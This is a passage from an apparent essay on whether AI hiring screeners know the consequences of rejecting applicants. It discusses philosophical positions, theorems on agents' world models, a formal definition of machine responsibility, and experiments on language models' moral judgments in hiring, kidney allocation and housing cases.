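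Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe current systems have Rawls's two capacities, or that future ones will develop them by accident. But they think leading language models can already pick out the morally relevant features of new cases, and do so more consistently than typical people when the wording changes.

One can also drop the sentience requirement and still judge current systems more strictly. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI has its own ethics if it works out moral principles for itself, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Consciousness is not among these conditions. Lu compares the chess computer Deep Blue, which evaluated positions using rules designed by humans, with AlphaGo, which found new Go strategies that professional players then studied. In Lu's view, current language models produce text that looks like moral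 judgment but cannot derive the principles they should follow. An instruction not to judge applicants by family status is a rule from outside. A screener would come closer to Lu's standard if it concluded on its own that penalizing employment gaps was unfair to carers and could defend this conclusion in unfamiliar cases. But most people also learn their principles from others, so the standard would need to distinguish learning a principle from having it imposed without excluding them.

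### Which kinds of knowledge the arguments rule out

These philosophers disagree about different things. The table sorts their positions by the four senses of knowing the consequences. "Open" means that the position gives no general reason to deny a machine that kind of knowledge.

| Position | Usable information | Prediction | Understanding | Moral understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | open | open | not from a program alone | not from a program alone |
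| Dennett | open | open | open | open |
| Haugeland, on the sweeping reading | open | open | not without caring | not without caring |
| Smith | open | open | open, as far as reckoning goes | not without ethical commitment |
| Hills | open | open | open | open, if the machine has the abilities |
| Véliz | open | open | open, except for what harm is like | not without sentience |
| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | open | open | open | open in principle |
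| Lu | open | open | open | open in principle, but not in current language models |

Searle thinks that the information in a computer exists only for the people who program it and interpret its output. His view is compatible with the weak sense, which requires only that researchers can get the information out.

None of these positions rules out a screening system that contains information about what happens to rejected applicants, or one that forecasts it accurately. The invented score model does neither, but only because of the fields and target variable its developers chose. Testing is needed to find out whether a language model can forecast what will happen to a particular applicant.

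## What a system must represent in order to reach its goal

A developer could give a screening system information about what happens to the people it rejects, or the system could learn it in training because it needs the information to reach its goal. A program that plays chess well, for example, must somehow represent how the pieces move. Several researchers have proved theorems about when a goal makes this kind of learning necessary. Their results give no reason to expect a score model to learn what happens to the people it rejects, mainly because its goal is so short-term.

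### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at reaching many different long-term goals must have an internal representation of its surroundings. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that the world is its own best model, meaning that an agent could behave intelligently without such a representation by reacting to what it meets.

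Here, the environment consists of a list of states, a list of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong they can be. It has to predict how the environment changes after an action, so a record of the present state alone does not count.

A goal is a condition that the agent must bring about now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, and the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the depth, n. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either complete a repair with several steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot does better to look for the engineer. A robot that chooses well in many such cases must somehow take into account how likely each option is to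 succeed.

In this paper, an agent is a policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. It need not be conscious, rational or built in any particular way, but it must be competent. A failure rate, d, measures competence by comparing the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with d = 0.25 reaches it with probability at least 0.6. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

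The proof works by giving the agent choices and watching which option it takes. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 30 percent of pushes, and an investigator wants to estimate this figure from the robot's behaviour alone. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It succeeds if it presses a green button and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens more than k times. The robot can't influence the door, so its best strategy is to press the button that matches the likelier result. When k is 2, a perfect agent presses red, since the door will open more than twice with probability 0.62. When k is 3, it presses green, since the door will open three times or fewer with probability 0.65. The investigator takes the value of k at which the robot switched to green, which is 3, subtracts a half and divides by the ten pushes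 to get 0.25, which is fairly close to 0.30.

The ten pushes make this a goal of depth 21, with two sub-goals for each push and one for the button. Deeper goals allow more pushes and better estimates. Theorem 1 of the paper limits the error. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then for any n greater than 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For an event that is as likely as not (P = 0.5), this gives the following limits.

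| Goal depth n | Perfect agent (d = 0) | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The error limits for n = 2 are useless, because guessing 0.5 for every probability is never wrong by more than 0.5. At a depth of 51, a perfect agent's choices narrow the probability to between 0.4 and 0.6, an error of at most 0.10. An agent can fail often and still contain a good model if its goals are long enough. With d = 0.9, it may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at a depth of 501 the error limit is again 0.10.

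The method is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, a perfect agent at a depth of 51 has an error limit of about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about that event. The worst effects of a rejection, such as homelessness, are probably among the rarest.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. The estimates were good even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit world model, which they then hid from the procedure.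 The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that is already there. The claim that an agent built without a model will acquire one depends on the proof.

The paper's theorem concerns usable information, the weakest of the four senses of knowing the consequences. An outsider could extract forecasts from the agent's choices even if the agent couldn't use them itself. The paper does not claim that an agent uses the model encoded in its policy, and it makes no claim about what the agent knows in any stronger sense.

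### Agents with only immediate goals

When n is 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate result, Theorem 2, about myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state that follows their first action. An optimal myopic agent picks the best action for every such goal, but nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from its policy.

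An agent might have two switches and a single goal, to have a lamp on at the next moment. If the left switch works with probability 0.9 and the right with probability 0.8, the agent presses the left. It also presses the left if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, so an observer can infer from its choice at most that the left switch is no worse than the right.

Setting the agent many different immediate goals would not tell an investigator more about the probabilities. The proof shows this by considering environments in which every action has the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An investigator who sees only the policy cannot rule out such an environment, so she cannot rule out any probability between 0 and 1. Goals that take several steps are different, because the agent has to weigh one chain of events against another, as the robot did with the door.

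### The score model as a myopic agent

Richens and colleagues do not discuss hiring, so applying their result to a score model is an extrapolation, and the fit is close but not exact. The model's only measure of success in training is how closely its output matches a recruiter's decision at the time. Whatever happens afterward with the applicant's rent or her search for work cannot change that measure.

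The score model differs from the agents in the theorem in two ways. First, an optimal myopic agent handles every immediate goal, while the score model has only one, so the score model's choices are less informative. Second, an agent in the theorem acts on its environment, while a score has no effect on a decision already in the records.

Two cities could have identical records of applications and recruiters' decisions but different outcomes for rejected analysts. In one city, they find other work within a month, while in the other, most are still looking after a year. The same training on the same records produces the same weights, so nobody could tell from a score model's weights which city it came from. If the local job market had influenced recruiters' decisions, the records would differ and the weights might too. But the weights would then reflect how recruiters responded to the job market,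 rather than what happened to the people they turned away.

A goal with more steps would partly change this. Suppose an employer wanted software to manage a pool of analysts over two years, rejecting some now and inviting them back when jobs opened. To do this well, the software would have to represent how a rejection affects the chance that someone is still available six months later. It could do so without representing whether the people still available had run out of money. The model that Li, Raymond and Bergman built to favour unfamiliar resumes also accounted for effects beyond the next decision, but only for what the firm would learn from its interviews.

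### Limits of the theorems

Theorem 2 shows that a myopic agent does not need a world model and that its choices would not reveal one. The agent might still have one for some other reason, and researchers could look for it in the system's internal activity.

A model can learn to represent something it was not trained to represent, as an experiment with the board game Othello shows. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only to predict legal next moves. The model nevertheless learned an internal representation of the board, as Richens and Everitt (2024) report in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. The representation covers only the present state of the board, so it is not a predictive world model in the strict sense.

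The language-model screener may be a similar case. Each rating is a single immediate decision, so its ratings alone might look like those of a myopic agent. But it may have formed a model of unemployment earlier, when it learned from a huge amount of text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) has a section on language models as implicit world models. Theorem 1 cannot settle whether a particular language model has an implicit model of unemployment, because the theorem would apply only if the language model were competent at long sequences of goals in applicants' lives. Success at long programming tasks would be evidence of a model of software, not of the job market.

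The theorems also assume a very simple environment. It has a finite number of states, its probabilities never change, the agent sees the full state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Job markets change from year to year, and an employer sees only an applicant's resume. The proof of Theorem 1 also requires the agent to return to the same state again and again, but some effects of a rejection are permanent, and a person who has lost a career or a home may never return to her earlier situation.

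*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. An agent that chooses partly at random must still contain a world model if its failure rate is below one half, even though some randomized algorithms solve a problem with less insight than their deterministic counterparts need. The limit on the error is looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.10 for P = 0.5, d = 0 and a depth of 51. Cifuentes still assumes a finite environment whose probabilities stay the same.

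### Causes and hidden differences

Transition probabilities do not always show what causes what. Richens and Everitt studied agents that know what has changed in their environment and keep making good decisions without retraining. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To keep judging the patients' risks well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases and symptoms are causally related.

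Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, an agent that makes the best decision under a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. The model covers every variable that directly or indirectly influences the agent's measure of success. If the agent's decisions are only nearly the best, it must have learned an approximate model, which may omit some weak causal links.

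A score model succeeds when its score is close to the recruiter's decision. The causes of that decision include the applicant's employment gap, the recruiter's distrust of gaps, and perhaps the father's stroke that led to the gap. A score model that stayed accurate when the employer brought in more tolerant recruiters, or when more applicants had taken time off to care for someone, would need to represent some of these causes. What happened to the applicant afterwards is an effect of the decision, so the theorem does not require even the most robust score model to represent it.

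The proof also covers only tasks, such as ordinary prediction, in which the agent's decision does not affect the circumstances that determine its success. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequential decisions that do affect those circumstances. Screening software would face such a task if an employer judged it by how rejected applicants fared. To do well under many changes of circumstance, the software would need a causal model of the applicants' lives after rejection.

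Richens and Everitt write that robust control is impossible without "understanding", which they put in quotation marks and use to mean learning a causal model. A causal model supplies part of what understanding requires, because it can be used to predict what would happen if something changed. But the proof shows only that a researcher could work out these predictions from the agent's decisions, so the agent itself might be unable to explain anything.

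In these theorems, the agent receives its goal or a description of what has changed. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that know their goal but must work out from experience which environment they are in. They prove that if two environments require different actions at the same point, a successful agent's memory at that point must differ between them.

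In their test, a simulated agent walks along a corridor to a fork and has to go up or down. In one version of the environment, the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying them. An agent without memory reached the correct end in 19 percent of trials, compared with 88 percent for one that could see its last few steps and actions. The researchers then used each agent's internal activity to predict which version it was in. On the first visit to the fork, their predictions were no better than chance. After the agents had tried one arm and come back, the predictions were 97 to 100 percent accurate for agents with memory and still at chance for the one without. The environment is tiny and was built to satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the results illustrate the proof but provide little evidence about larger systems.

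Yamin and colleagues call two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are close to the best in both, for every goal and in every state. An agent can succeed in such environments without distinguishing between them. The two cities with identical records are control-equivalent for the score model because the same scores are best in both. The model can therefore do its job perfectly even if it cannot distinguish a city where rejection costs a month's pay from one where it costs a year's.

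### A formal definition of responsibility

A system that did represent what a rejection does to people might be responsible for the result. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) proposes a definition of when it would be, in a form that software could use to make its own decisions. Roughly, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

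Put this way, the definition is circular, because it uses the idea of responsibility to define responsibility. Beckers removes the circle by stating the belief in terms of the agent's own probabilities. The agent meets the epistemic condition if there was another action for which, by its own estimates, one of the following holds:

- The outcome would have been less likely.
- The outcome would have been equally likely, but the agent would have been less likely to be a cause of it.

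An action counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough for the outcome, and if some other action would not have led to the outcome by the same route. This definition covers cases with more causes than the outcome needed. If two snipers hit the same victim in the heart at the same moment, each shot is a cause of the death, even though the victim would have died without it.

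Beckers compares the definition with two rivals. Braham and van Hees ask whether the agent could have made itself less likely to cause the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not define moral responsibility explicitly, but Beckers derives from their work a definition based on whether the agent could have made the outcome less likely.

Suppose an employer runs every resume through two screeners and rejects anyone either one fails. Both fail the same applicant, and each was certain that the other would. Neither could have made her rejection less likely, so neither is responsible under the approach Beckers derives from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Beckers finds this result unacceptable in a similar case about a firing squad. Under Beckers's definition, both screeners are responsible because each could have avoided being a cause of the rejection without making it more likely.

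Braham and van Hees have trouble with a different case. An assassin turns on a switch, knowingly raising the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Because of odd wiring, he has a 0.4 chance of being a cause of the explosion if he turns the switch on and a 0.6 chance if he leaves it off. Their condition excuses him because he chose the option that made him less likely to be a cause. Beckers avoids this result by considering the probability of the outcome first and using the probability of causing it only to break ties. According to Beckers, Braham and van Hees's framework also cannot represent indirect causes. That would be a serious drawback in hiring, where a rejection usually leads to hardship through lost income.

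### Two systems that reject the same applicant

Beckers does not apply the definition to hiring, so this example is new and its figures are invented. Hardship here means that the applicant with the 18-month gap uses up her savings within six months. Suppose a forecasting system puts the probability of hardship at 0.30 if it rejects her and 0.10 if it advances her to an interview. It rejects her, and she uses up her savings.

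The system meets the epistemic condition, because 0.30 is greater than 0.10. Whether it is responsible then depends on whether the rejection caused the hardship. On the simplest reading of the estimates, 10 out of 100 applicants like her would use up their savings whatever the system did, and 20 more would do so only if it rejected them. If it rejected all 100, it would be responsible for the hardship of those 20. If this applicant is one of the 10, perhaps because her father's care would have used up her savings anyway, the system is not responsible for her hardship, even though its estimates were the same.

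Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. In this example, rejecting her raises the probability of hardship by 0.20. On the simple reading, it also raises the probability that the system causes hardship by 0.20, since advancing her would never cause any. If the system is responsible, the degree is therefore:

0.20 + α × 0.20

The weight α is how much causing an outcome matters compared with making it more likely, and Beckers does not fix its value. With α = 0.5, the degree is 0.30.

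Suppose that the original score model rejects her. It has no variable for hardship, so it has no estimate of how probable hardship is after a rejection or an advancement. Strictly speaking, Beckers's formulas do not apply, because they assume that the agent's model includes the outcome as a variable. The natural reading is that the score model fails the epistemic condition. Counting the missing estimates as zero would not change this, because rejection and advancement would then have equal probabilities of hardship and of causing it. The score model is therefore not responsible, although its rejection may have harmed her just as much.

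An employer could exploit this by deleting the hardship estimates from the forecasting system, which would free the system of responsibility without helping any applicant. A person could not escape responsibility as easily under the ordinary epistemic condition, because it also covers what an agent should have been aware of, while Beckers's formula uses only the estimates the agent actually has. But Beckers's definition can also apply to the people who run the system. The applicant scored 0.41, so a manager who set the cut-off at 0.55 could have let her through by setting it at 0.40. If the manager believed that a lower cut-off would spare some applicants hardship, the manager may well meet the epistemic condition.

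The result also depends on how one describes the outcome. If the employer has only one post to fill, advancing this applicant may just move the hardship to someone else. The forecasting system might then estimate that rejecting her leaves her worse off, but that somebody will run out of savings either way. In that case, it could be responsible for her running out of savings but not for the fact that somebody did.

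### Whether meeting the definition amounts to knowing

A system as simple as a spreadsheet could meet the epistemic condition. The spreadsheet might have 0.30 in one cell, 0.10 in another, and a rule that rejects anyone who scores below a cut-off. If the two cells count as its estimates, it meets the condition even if the rule never uses them. Few people would say that the spreadsheet knew what it was doing to the applicant.

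Beckers assumes that a current AI system controls any action that results from its program running correctly, and does not ask whether the spreadsheet had control. This is a reasonable way to isolate the other conditions, but it means we cannot use the definition to determine whether a machine has the kind of control that makes a person responsible.

The estimates need not be accurate. If the forecasting system reversed the two figures, estimating 0.10 after rejection and 0.30 after advancement, it would not be responsible under the definition for any hardship its rejections caused. The definition therefore requires something closer to belief than to knowledge. Many philosophers require no more than true belief for blame, so this isn't necessarily a flaw in a definition of responsibility.

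The definition also requires very little understanding. The figures 0.30 and 0.10 show only the difference between rejecting the applicant and advancing her, not how that difference would change if she had a year's savings or a partner with a salary. Beckers's framework allows a causal model that could show this, but doesn't require one for a system to be responsible.

Beckers's definition of responsibility doesn't require moral understanding, since it applies in the same way whether the rejected candidate runs out of money or finds a better job. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame and praise and as a precondition for both. A definition of blame would also have to cover whether the outcome was harmful, whether the alternative was better, and what the agent would have given up by acting differently. An employer that turns down a weaker candidate for good reasons may be responsible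 for her hardship in Beckers's sense without deserving blame.

It is unclear what a language-model screener's estimates are. The model might put the probability of hardship at 0.30 for one wording of a question about the applicant and at 0.15 for another. The definition assumes that the agent has a single set of probabilities before it acts. If a language model's answers varied widely with the wording, it would be hard to say whether the model believed it could have avoided the outcome.

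## Experiments on language models that judge people

Researchers can measure how a language model judges people and chooses between them even if its estimates about an applicant change with the wording of the question. They have to test separately whether the model recognises what is at stake for a person and whether that recognition affects its decision. A model could write a perceptive paragraph about the invented applicant's savings and then rate her as if it had never read about them. That would not always be a fault, because a recruiter who feels sorry for an applicant may still be right to choose someone better qualified.

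The experiments in this section give a language model a text and record its answers. They provide no evidence about score models, which cannot take a description of a patient or a family as input. A vendor might sell both kinds of software as "AI screening", but a buyer could learn nothing about the score model from a language model's good results.

### Moral competence and moral performance

A language model can give a morally acceptable answer for a bad reason. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew in 2026 between moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Suppose a language-model screener sends the invented applicant forward. Doing so because caring for a father doesn't make anyone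 a worse analyst would be a sign of competence, but a screener that sends forward everyone whose resume contains the word "parent" would give the same answer without that competence. Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem, since a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

Libert and colleagues try to measure part of moral competence from behaviour alone, without deciding which answers are right. They propose four conditions:

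- Rewording a case without changing anything morally relevant should not change the decision.
- As one harm or risk grows, decisions may stay the same or switch at some point, but should not go back and forth.
- Repeated runs of the same case should mostly agree.
- The model should not choose an option if everyone involved prefers another one and the rules permit it.

In one of the study's three scenarios, a customer-support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had earlier turned one down for lack of money. The price rises in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. The researchers worded the scenario in five ways and ran each combination of price and wording 100 times on each of nine leading models. None of the models behaved coherently across all three scenarios. When severity stayed the same, rewording the scenario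 changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. Over 100 runs, a rate of 50 percent typically varies by about 5 points by chance, so chance cannot explain so large a difference.

Meeting these conditions would be weak evidence of understanding. The invented score model meets the first three, because the same fields always give the same score and a longer gap always lowers it. Failing them is more informative, because if a model's recommendation depends mainly on how someone phrased the case, the customer's pension does not decide it.

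### Noticing what matters in a case

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divided moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and saying what further information would help. In their first experiment, six language models and 22 people without philosophical training answered questions about 12 cases from published research. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay respondents on any task, and several did better.

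Published cases make the first task easy because they leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie", which make the relevant features obvious. The cases may also have been in the models' training data. For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded language and added irrelevant details around the relevant features. They also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the results.

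A statistical model turned the comparisons into a number b for each language model. The estimated chance that an assessor prefers its answer to the lay respondent's is 1/(1 + e^(−b)), the same formula that produced the invented applicant's score. For the task of identifying relevant features, the published values of b give these percentages:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
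| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Three of the six models did worse than lay people at noticing what mattered in the new cases. None of the six did significantly worse at explaining why features mattered or at drawing a conclusion. A language model that screens resumes also has to notice what matters, for example when one line about a father's illness appears between a list of software and a list of certificates.

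The gaps are modest, and Kilov and colleagues used the best human answer to each case, so they compared the models' answers with good lay answers rather than typical ones. GPT-4o, one of the models whose answers were not rated lower, had helped to rewrite the new cases. The assessors did not rate the philosophers above the lay respondents. Perhaps philosophers have no advantage in everyday cases, or lay assessors cannot detect one, in which case they may also have missed differences between the models. All six models date from early 2025 or before.

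*MoReBench* (2025), a dataset of 1,000 moral dilemmas, gives a more optimistic result. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers, with at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might be that the answer identifies everyone affected. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and each criterion counts according to the weight an expert gave it.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this procedure makes models look worse than they are. A model's open-ended answer loses marks for every consideration it leaves out, although a good answer need not mention everything. They instead gave the models the experts' task of writing the list of criteria. On 100 cases, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 83.6 and 89.0 percent of the content of the human lists, while the same models'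 open-ended answers scored between 68 and 72. Lazar also worked on the study by Kilov and colleagues.

Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the human experts' list. They also found that 44 percent of the human lists broke the dataset's own rule that criteria should be general. After Zhu and Lazar rewrote those lists, the models' scores for open-ended answers rose by an average of 18.4 points.

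The list-writing test may not measure whether a model recognises what matters in a particular case. Four small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, captured between 81.2 and 86.2 percent of the human content, and two of them did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their open-ended answers scored only 53.5 to 58.4. If the test barely separates weak models from strong ones, models may score well mostly by listing many of the usual considerations, such as honesty, consent and effects on third parties. Another limitation is that the judge was a language model. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge, but accept that organising it into a sound answer is a different ability.

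Their result is compatible with that of Kilov and colleagues. If asked to list everything that might matter when rejecting a carer, a current model would probably cover most of what an expert would mention. When screening for an employer, the model instead has to pick out the one relevant line in a file while following instructions about something else, and the evidence that models do this reliably is weaker.

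Irrelevant text can also change a model's moral choices. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), researchers placed short texts before moral questions and gave them to four language models. The 30 texts were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell. When the right answer was obvious, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose it by more than 30 percent on average.

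That figure comes from one very small model, which also chose worse after reading pleasant and neutral texts. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered a model's probability of choosing the right action by at most a little over 10 percent. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, showed no significant shift when it judged other people's behaviour, although unpleasant texts did affect its own choices in the obvious cases. Shaw and colleagues did not run new tests on people, but they cite older experiments in which people behaved more helpfully after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpfully near a noisy lawnmower. Some sensitivity to irrelevant details is therefore compatible with the kind of understanding people have, but it is still a good reason to keep such details, like a cover letter's account of a terrible commute, out of what a screening model reads.

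### Who should get the kidney

A medical experiment in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) shows most clearly the difference between what a model recognises and what it decides. Two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of behaviour that damages health, and Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. The researchers tested 12 language models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning before answering. Each of the resulting 19 configurations played a study participant in ten separate sessions per condition. The human answers came from a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues that used the same scenarios.

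The models and the people gave Patient B nearly the same average rating for responsibility for the behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. They disagreed about who should get the kidney. Of the people, 67.6 percent gave it to Patient A, 3.2 percent gave it to Patient B, and the rest left it to chance. The models chose Patient A in 9.4 percent of answers with the reasoning mode on and 24.7 percent with it off. Most configurations chose a random draw almost every time.

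A patient's responsibility for their illness matters to who should get the kidney only if people who helped cause their own illness should have a weaker claim to treatment. There is no consensus on that principle. A doctor might well believe that a smoker is responsible for smoking and still think that both patients deserve an equal chance. The models' answers therefore don't by themselves show that they use the word "responsible" without grasping what follows from it.

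Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models apply a principle of equal treatment, and their evidence for this is fairly good:

- Asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, the models averaged 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the people averaged 3.9.
- The models still preferred a random draw when the researchers reworded that option as flipping a coin or leaving it to chance, and when they asked about the kidney without first asking about responsibility.
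- Turning on the reasoning mode raised the responsibility ratings in five of the seven families of models, but did not make them favour Patient A more. If the models had simply failed to connect responsibility with the decision, more reasoning might have helped them do so.

A variation involving hip surgery also suggests that a model may be following a principle. In this variation, smoking had not caused the patient's condition but made recovery harder. Claude Haiku without the reasoning mode had decided at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial that involved smoking, but it gave the hip operation to the non-smoker in 85 percent of trials. A doctor who cares more about results than blame might make the same distinction. However, few other models changed in this way, and the average shift was not statistically significant.

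The alternative explanation is that developers train models to give answers that don't look discriminatory, and giving everyone an equal chance is the safest such answer. Hosseini and colleagues reply that training cannot fully explain the result, because the models also call any other approach unfair. This reply is weak, since the same training could easily produce both the random choice and that statement. But people also acquire their principles through upbringing and approval, so a trained principle could still be a real one. The experiment makes it unlikely that the models fail to understand responsibility, but it doesn't show whether they hold a moral stance or have only learned a habit.

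Some models behaved differently from the majority. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern overall, but it gave the kidney to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers.

The study also tested something close to the epistemic condition by varying what Patient B knew or could have found out. Patient B either knew that the behaviour could cause kidney failure, did not know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way of knowing. People's ratings hardly differed between the three versions. The models treated the first two much alike but assigned far less responsibility and fault in the third. Without the reasoning mode, they chose Patient A in 37.4 percent of cases when Patient B knew the risk and 12.6 percent when Patient B had no easy way of knowing. False reassurance from another person or an AI system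 excused Patient B about as much as having no easy way of knowing.

This is close to what many philosophers say about culpable ignorance, and it is some evidence that the models apply the condition to cases rather than just recite it. But medical ethics textbooks discuss informed choice at length, so a model could have learned the pattern from them. The experiment also doesn't test how a model's response changes with the stakes, because both patients need the kidney equally.

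An earlier study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), came closer to varying the stakes. It gave nine models pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and the models answered 14 questions 60 times each. Like most people, they tended to favour younger patients and lighter drinkers. When only the number of dependants differed, people mostly favoured the patient with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer, even though it had been told how many people depended on each.

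Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely chose to flip a coin, which seems to contradict the later result from Hosseini and colleagues. Hosseini and colleagues explain that the patients in their own study differed only in behaviour, so a model that set behaviour aside had no other basis for choosing. In the earlier study, the model could usually decide by age or a health problem. This explanation is plausible, and it means we shouldn't expect a hiring model to favour lotteries, since two applicants nearly always differ in some way relevant to the job.

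### Weighing a worker's experience against results

Hardship did not appear in the work-assignment experiments by Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, but the experience of the person affected did. People and language models played a manager who had to give a task to either a human worker or an AI system. They received figures for how accurate each would be and for how much the human would enjoy the task compared with other available work. The researchers fitted the decisions to this formula, where σ is the curve that turns any number into a probability:

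probability of choosing the human = σ(a + b × accuracy advantage + c × enjoyment)

Here, a is a constant, and the accuracy advantage is the human's accuracy minus the AI system's. The ratio b/c is the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy. For the first 200 people, the ratio was about 3.5. If the AI system was 10 points more accurate, the human's enjoyment of the task had to reach about 35 points for people to be equally likely to choose either.

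Another 600 people also learned how important the project was. The paper calls this importance "stakes", which refers to the project's results, not to what happens to the worker's life. People's ratio rose from 2.96 for unimportant projects to 4.03 and then 6.11 for the most important ones. All 21 language models also gave enjoyment less weight as importance rose, and most changed far more sharply than people did. Between the least and most important projects, the models' ratio rose by a median of 18.1, compared with 3.2 for people. On unimportant projects, 17 of the 21 models gave the worker's enjoyment more weight than people did. On the most important ones, 19 gave it less, and five never let it override accuracy.

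These results show that information about a person's experience can change a language model's decision, and suggest that a few words about the employer's needs may be enough to cancel the effect. If an employer described every vacancy as critical, a screener might ignore everything about the applicant except her qualifications, although hardship and enjoyment may not affect decisions in the same way. The design does not test whether models recognize what a person experiences, because Collins and colleagues gave them enjoyment as a number, which a model could weigh without any grasp of what boring work is like.

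Data on reasoning length were available for ten of the models. All ten generated more reasoning text when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted, which suggests that they registered the conflict. Nine generated less for the most important projects than for the least important ones, but this may only mean that a decision is easier when accuracy outweighs everything else.

### Deciding which homeless household comes first

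*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used real records from people who needed homelessness services. Caseworkers in St. Louis use scores from a questionnaire about housing history, health and social support to help decide who gets scarce long-term housing. The researchers had two language models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, compare pairs of households using their questionnaire answers, then combined the comparisons into a ranking. They used only models that ran on their own computers, to protect the households' privacy.

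They ran the whole procedure twice with each model and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Households | Number | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second | Llama against official scores | DeepSeek against official scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 and −0.19 | 0.12 and 0.07 |
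| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 and −0.20 | 0.22 and 0.17 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 and −0.16 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

The models ranked households very differently from one run to the next. Some of this variation may come from the method, which compared only about 40 percent of the possible pairs, chosen at random. But a household's place in the queue would still have depended heavily on which run the agency used.

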